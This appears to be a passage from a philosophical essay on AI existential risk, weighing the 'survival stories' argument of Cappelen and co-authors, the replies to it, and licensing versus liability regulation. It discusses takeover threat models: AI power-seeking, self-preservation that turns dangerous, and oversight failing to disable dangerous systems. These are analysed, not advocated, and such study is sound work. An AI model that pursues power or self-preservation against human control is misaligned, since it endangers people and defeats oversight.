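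None of this makes a takeover impossible, or even unlikely. There may be good direct evidence that an advanced agent could carry one out, such as the security failures that less capable systems have already exploited. A critic can reasonably reject the rule and ask for that evidence instead.

### Asking how humanity survives

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, starts with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then groups the ways humanity could survive according to which premise fails.

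| Survival story | Premise that fails | A main challenge they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | First | Recent progress, and the talent and money going into more |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | First | A race that no single developer can stop |
| Alignment: the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Second | Competition over resources and control |
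| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | Small risks that add up over thousands of years |

They say this "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics to explain how humanity will survive". A sceptic can no longer just call a story of destruction speculative, because the survival stories may be speculative too.

To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is about 6%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, they report a range of roughly 24% to 81%, though the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

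It is fair to ask for such estimates from someone who is confident that humanity will survive. But Cappelen and his co-authors also say that optimists must respond to the challenges "story by story". That asks for too much, because survival requires only one story to succeed, and it is the pessimist who needs all four to fail. Someone who has good grounds for 99% confidence that alignment will succeed if both plateaus fail can put the risk at no more than 1% without defending the other three stories.

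The time frame makes the sceptic's task even harder. Cappelen and his co-authors ask about survival over a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. A sceptic who claims only that the next century is fairly safe still has to explain why the following millennia would be too.

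Some of the published replies disagree about who has the burden of proof. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sees it as an advantage that the approach shifts the burden onto people who are confident of survival. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the approach shows that neither side has the burden, because neither view is the default and each side should be confident only if it has strong arguments. Dung's reading seems better, because anyone can turn an argument for destruction into a list of survival stories by negating its premises, or do the reverse, and rewording a question this way can't create a duty to answer it.

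### A reply, and what it changed

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, accepts the challenge for one of the four stories. He argues that Cappelen and his co-authors haven't given strong enough reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed, though he doesn't try to prove that it will. They had predicted conflict because companies will build AI workers to serve some people's interests over others'. Svarc points out that nation-states also serve some people over others and come into conflict, yet this alone doesn't seriously challenge the view that they won't destroy humanity. To challenge that view, one would want a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

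Svarc's objection about instrumental convergence resembles Thorstad's in that an agent can find power useful without wanting it regardless of the consequences. To conclude that AI will destroy humanity, Cappelen and his co-authors need the stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best option even if it destroys humanity. Svarc says they never defend this premise.

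He also complains that they call their challenges "significant" without defining the word. They reject the strong optimist, who gives every story a 90% chance, so he takes the standard to be whether their arguments make 90% confidence in alignment unreasonable, and he thinks they don't.

In their response, Cappelen and his co-authors say they meant to argue that alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. They also supply some of the mechanism Svarc asked for. States deter one another because their power is comparable, and humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. An ordinary desire for self-preservation could also become dangerous if people treat AI systems very badly. They divide this second route into three steps: the AI seeks power and self-preservation, people treat it very badly, and catastrophe follows. With invented probabilities of 80%, 50%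 and 20%, the route would have an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe. They need it to lower the chance of alignment by only a few percentage points.

They also say that Svarc's point about instrumental convergence doesn't affect their argument, because they claim only that alignment is less certain than the strong optimist thinks. This is not quite fair to Svarc, who had used the same standard. But without telling a survival story of his own, he got them to state a more modest claim and give more support for it. Critics of the 2022 paper can likewise answer its case by showing that it lacks support.

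Dung also objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check, even if none shares human goals. If the estimates leave out some ways to survive, they give only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and his co-authors agree in principle, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not. An unlisted reason could keep him away, but it would be surprising. The comparison slightly overstates how complete their list is likely to be, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never lived alongside extremely powerful AI.

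The same objection applies to Cohen's figure of at least 39%, which he also reached by listing routes to survival. His list omits a route in which an agent satisfies all six assumptions but stops expanding early enough to leave people some energy.

### When doubt should stop a developer

A government has to either allow a project or not, even if the debate about it leaves both sides unsure. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, observed that theorists had distinguished five types of burden of proof in persuasion but had hardly studied how burdens work when people deliberate about what to do. Godden and Wells (2022) later argued that someone who proposes an action has to show that it is possible in at least one of four senses, one of which is practical. People who propose a ban or a licensing scheme therefore have their own burden, in addition to any they want to place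 on developers.

Someone can accept the argument for catastrophe without supporting a law that requires developers to show their systems are safe. Cappelen and his co-authors compare licensing, where a developer must satisfy a regulator before releasing a system, with liability, where the developer releases it and pays for any damage. They think an accident may finally persuade governments to ban dangerous research. People who agree may have a reason to prefer liability, because licensing would prevent more accidents. Cappelen and his co-authors add that they don't support causing accidents. Vredenburgh worries that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means.

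She also explains why even a cautious law could allow the risk. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, but the principle doesn't specify whether to judge decisions separately or together. Suppose developers take 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who judged each step separately might approve all 1,000 because each risk is so small, although together they carry a risk of about 10%.

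Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development makes the next more likely, so regulators should count that effect when they judge the current year. They add that the accumulated risk must eventually exceed whatever limit the principle sets, even if nobody can tell exactly when. A law that required developers to show safety would have to define what they must show to be safe. If it covered only the next model, a developer could comply every time while the total risk kept growing.
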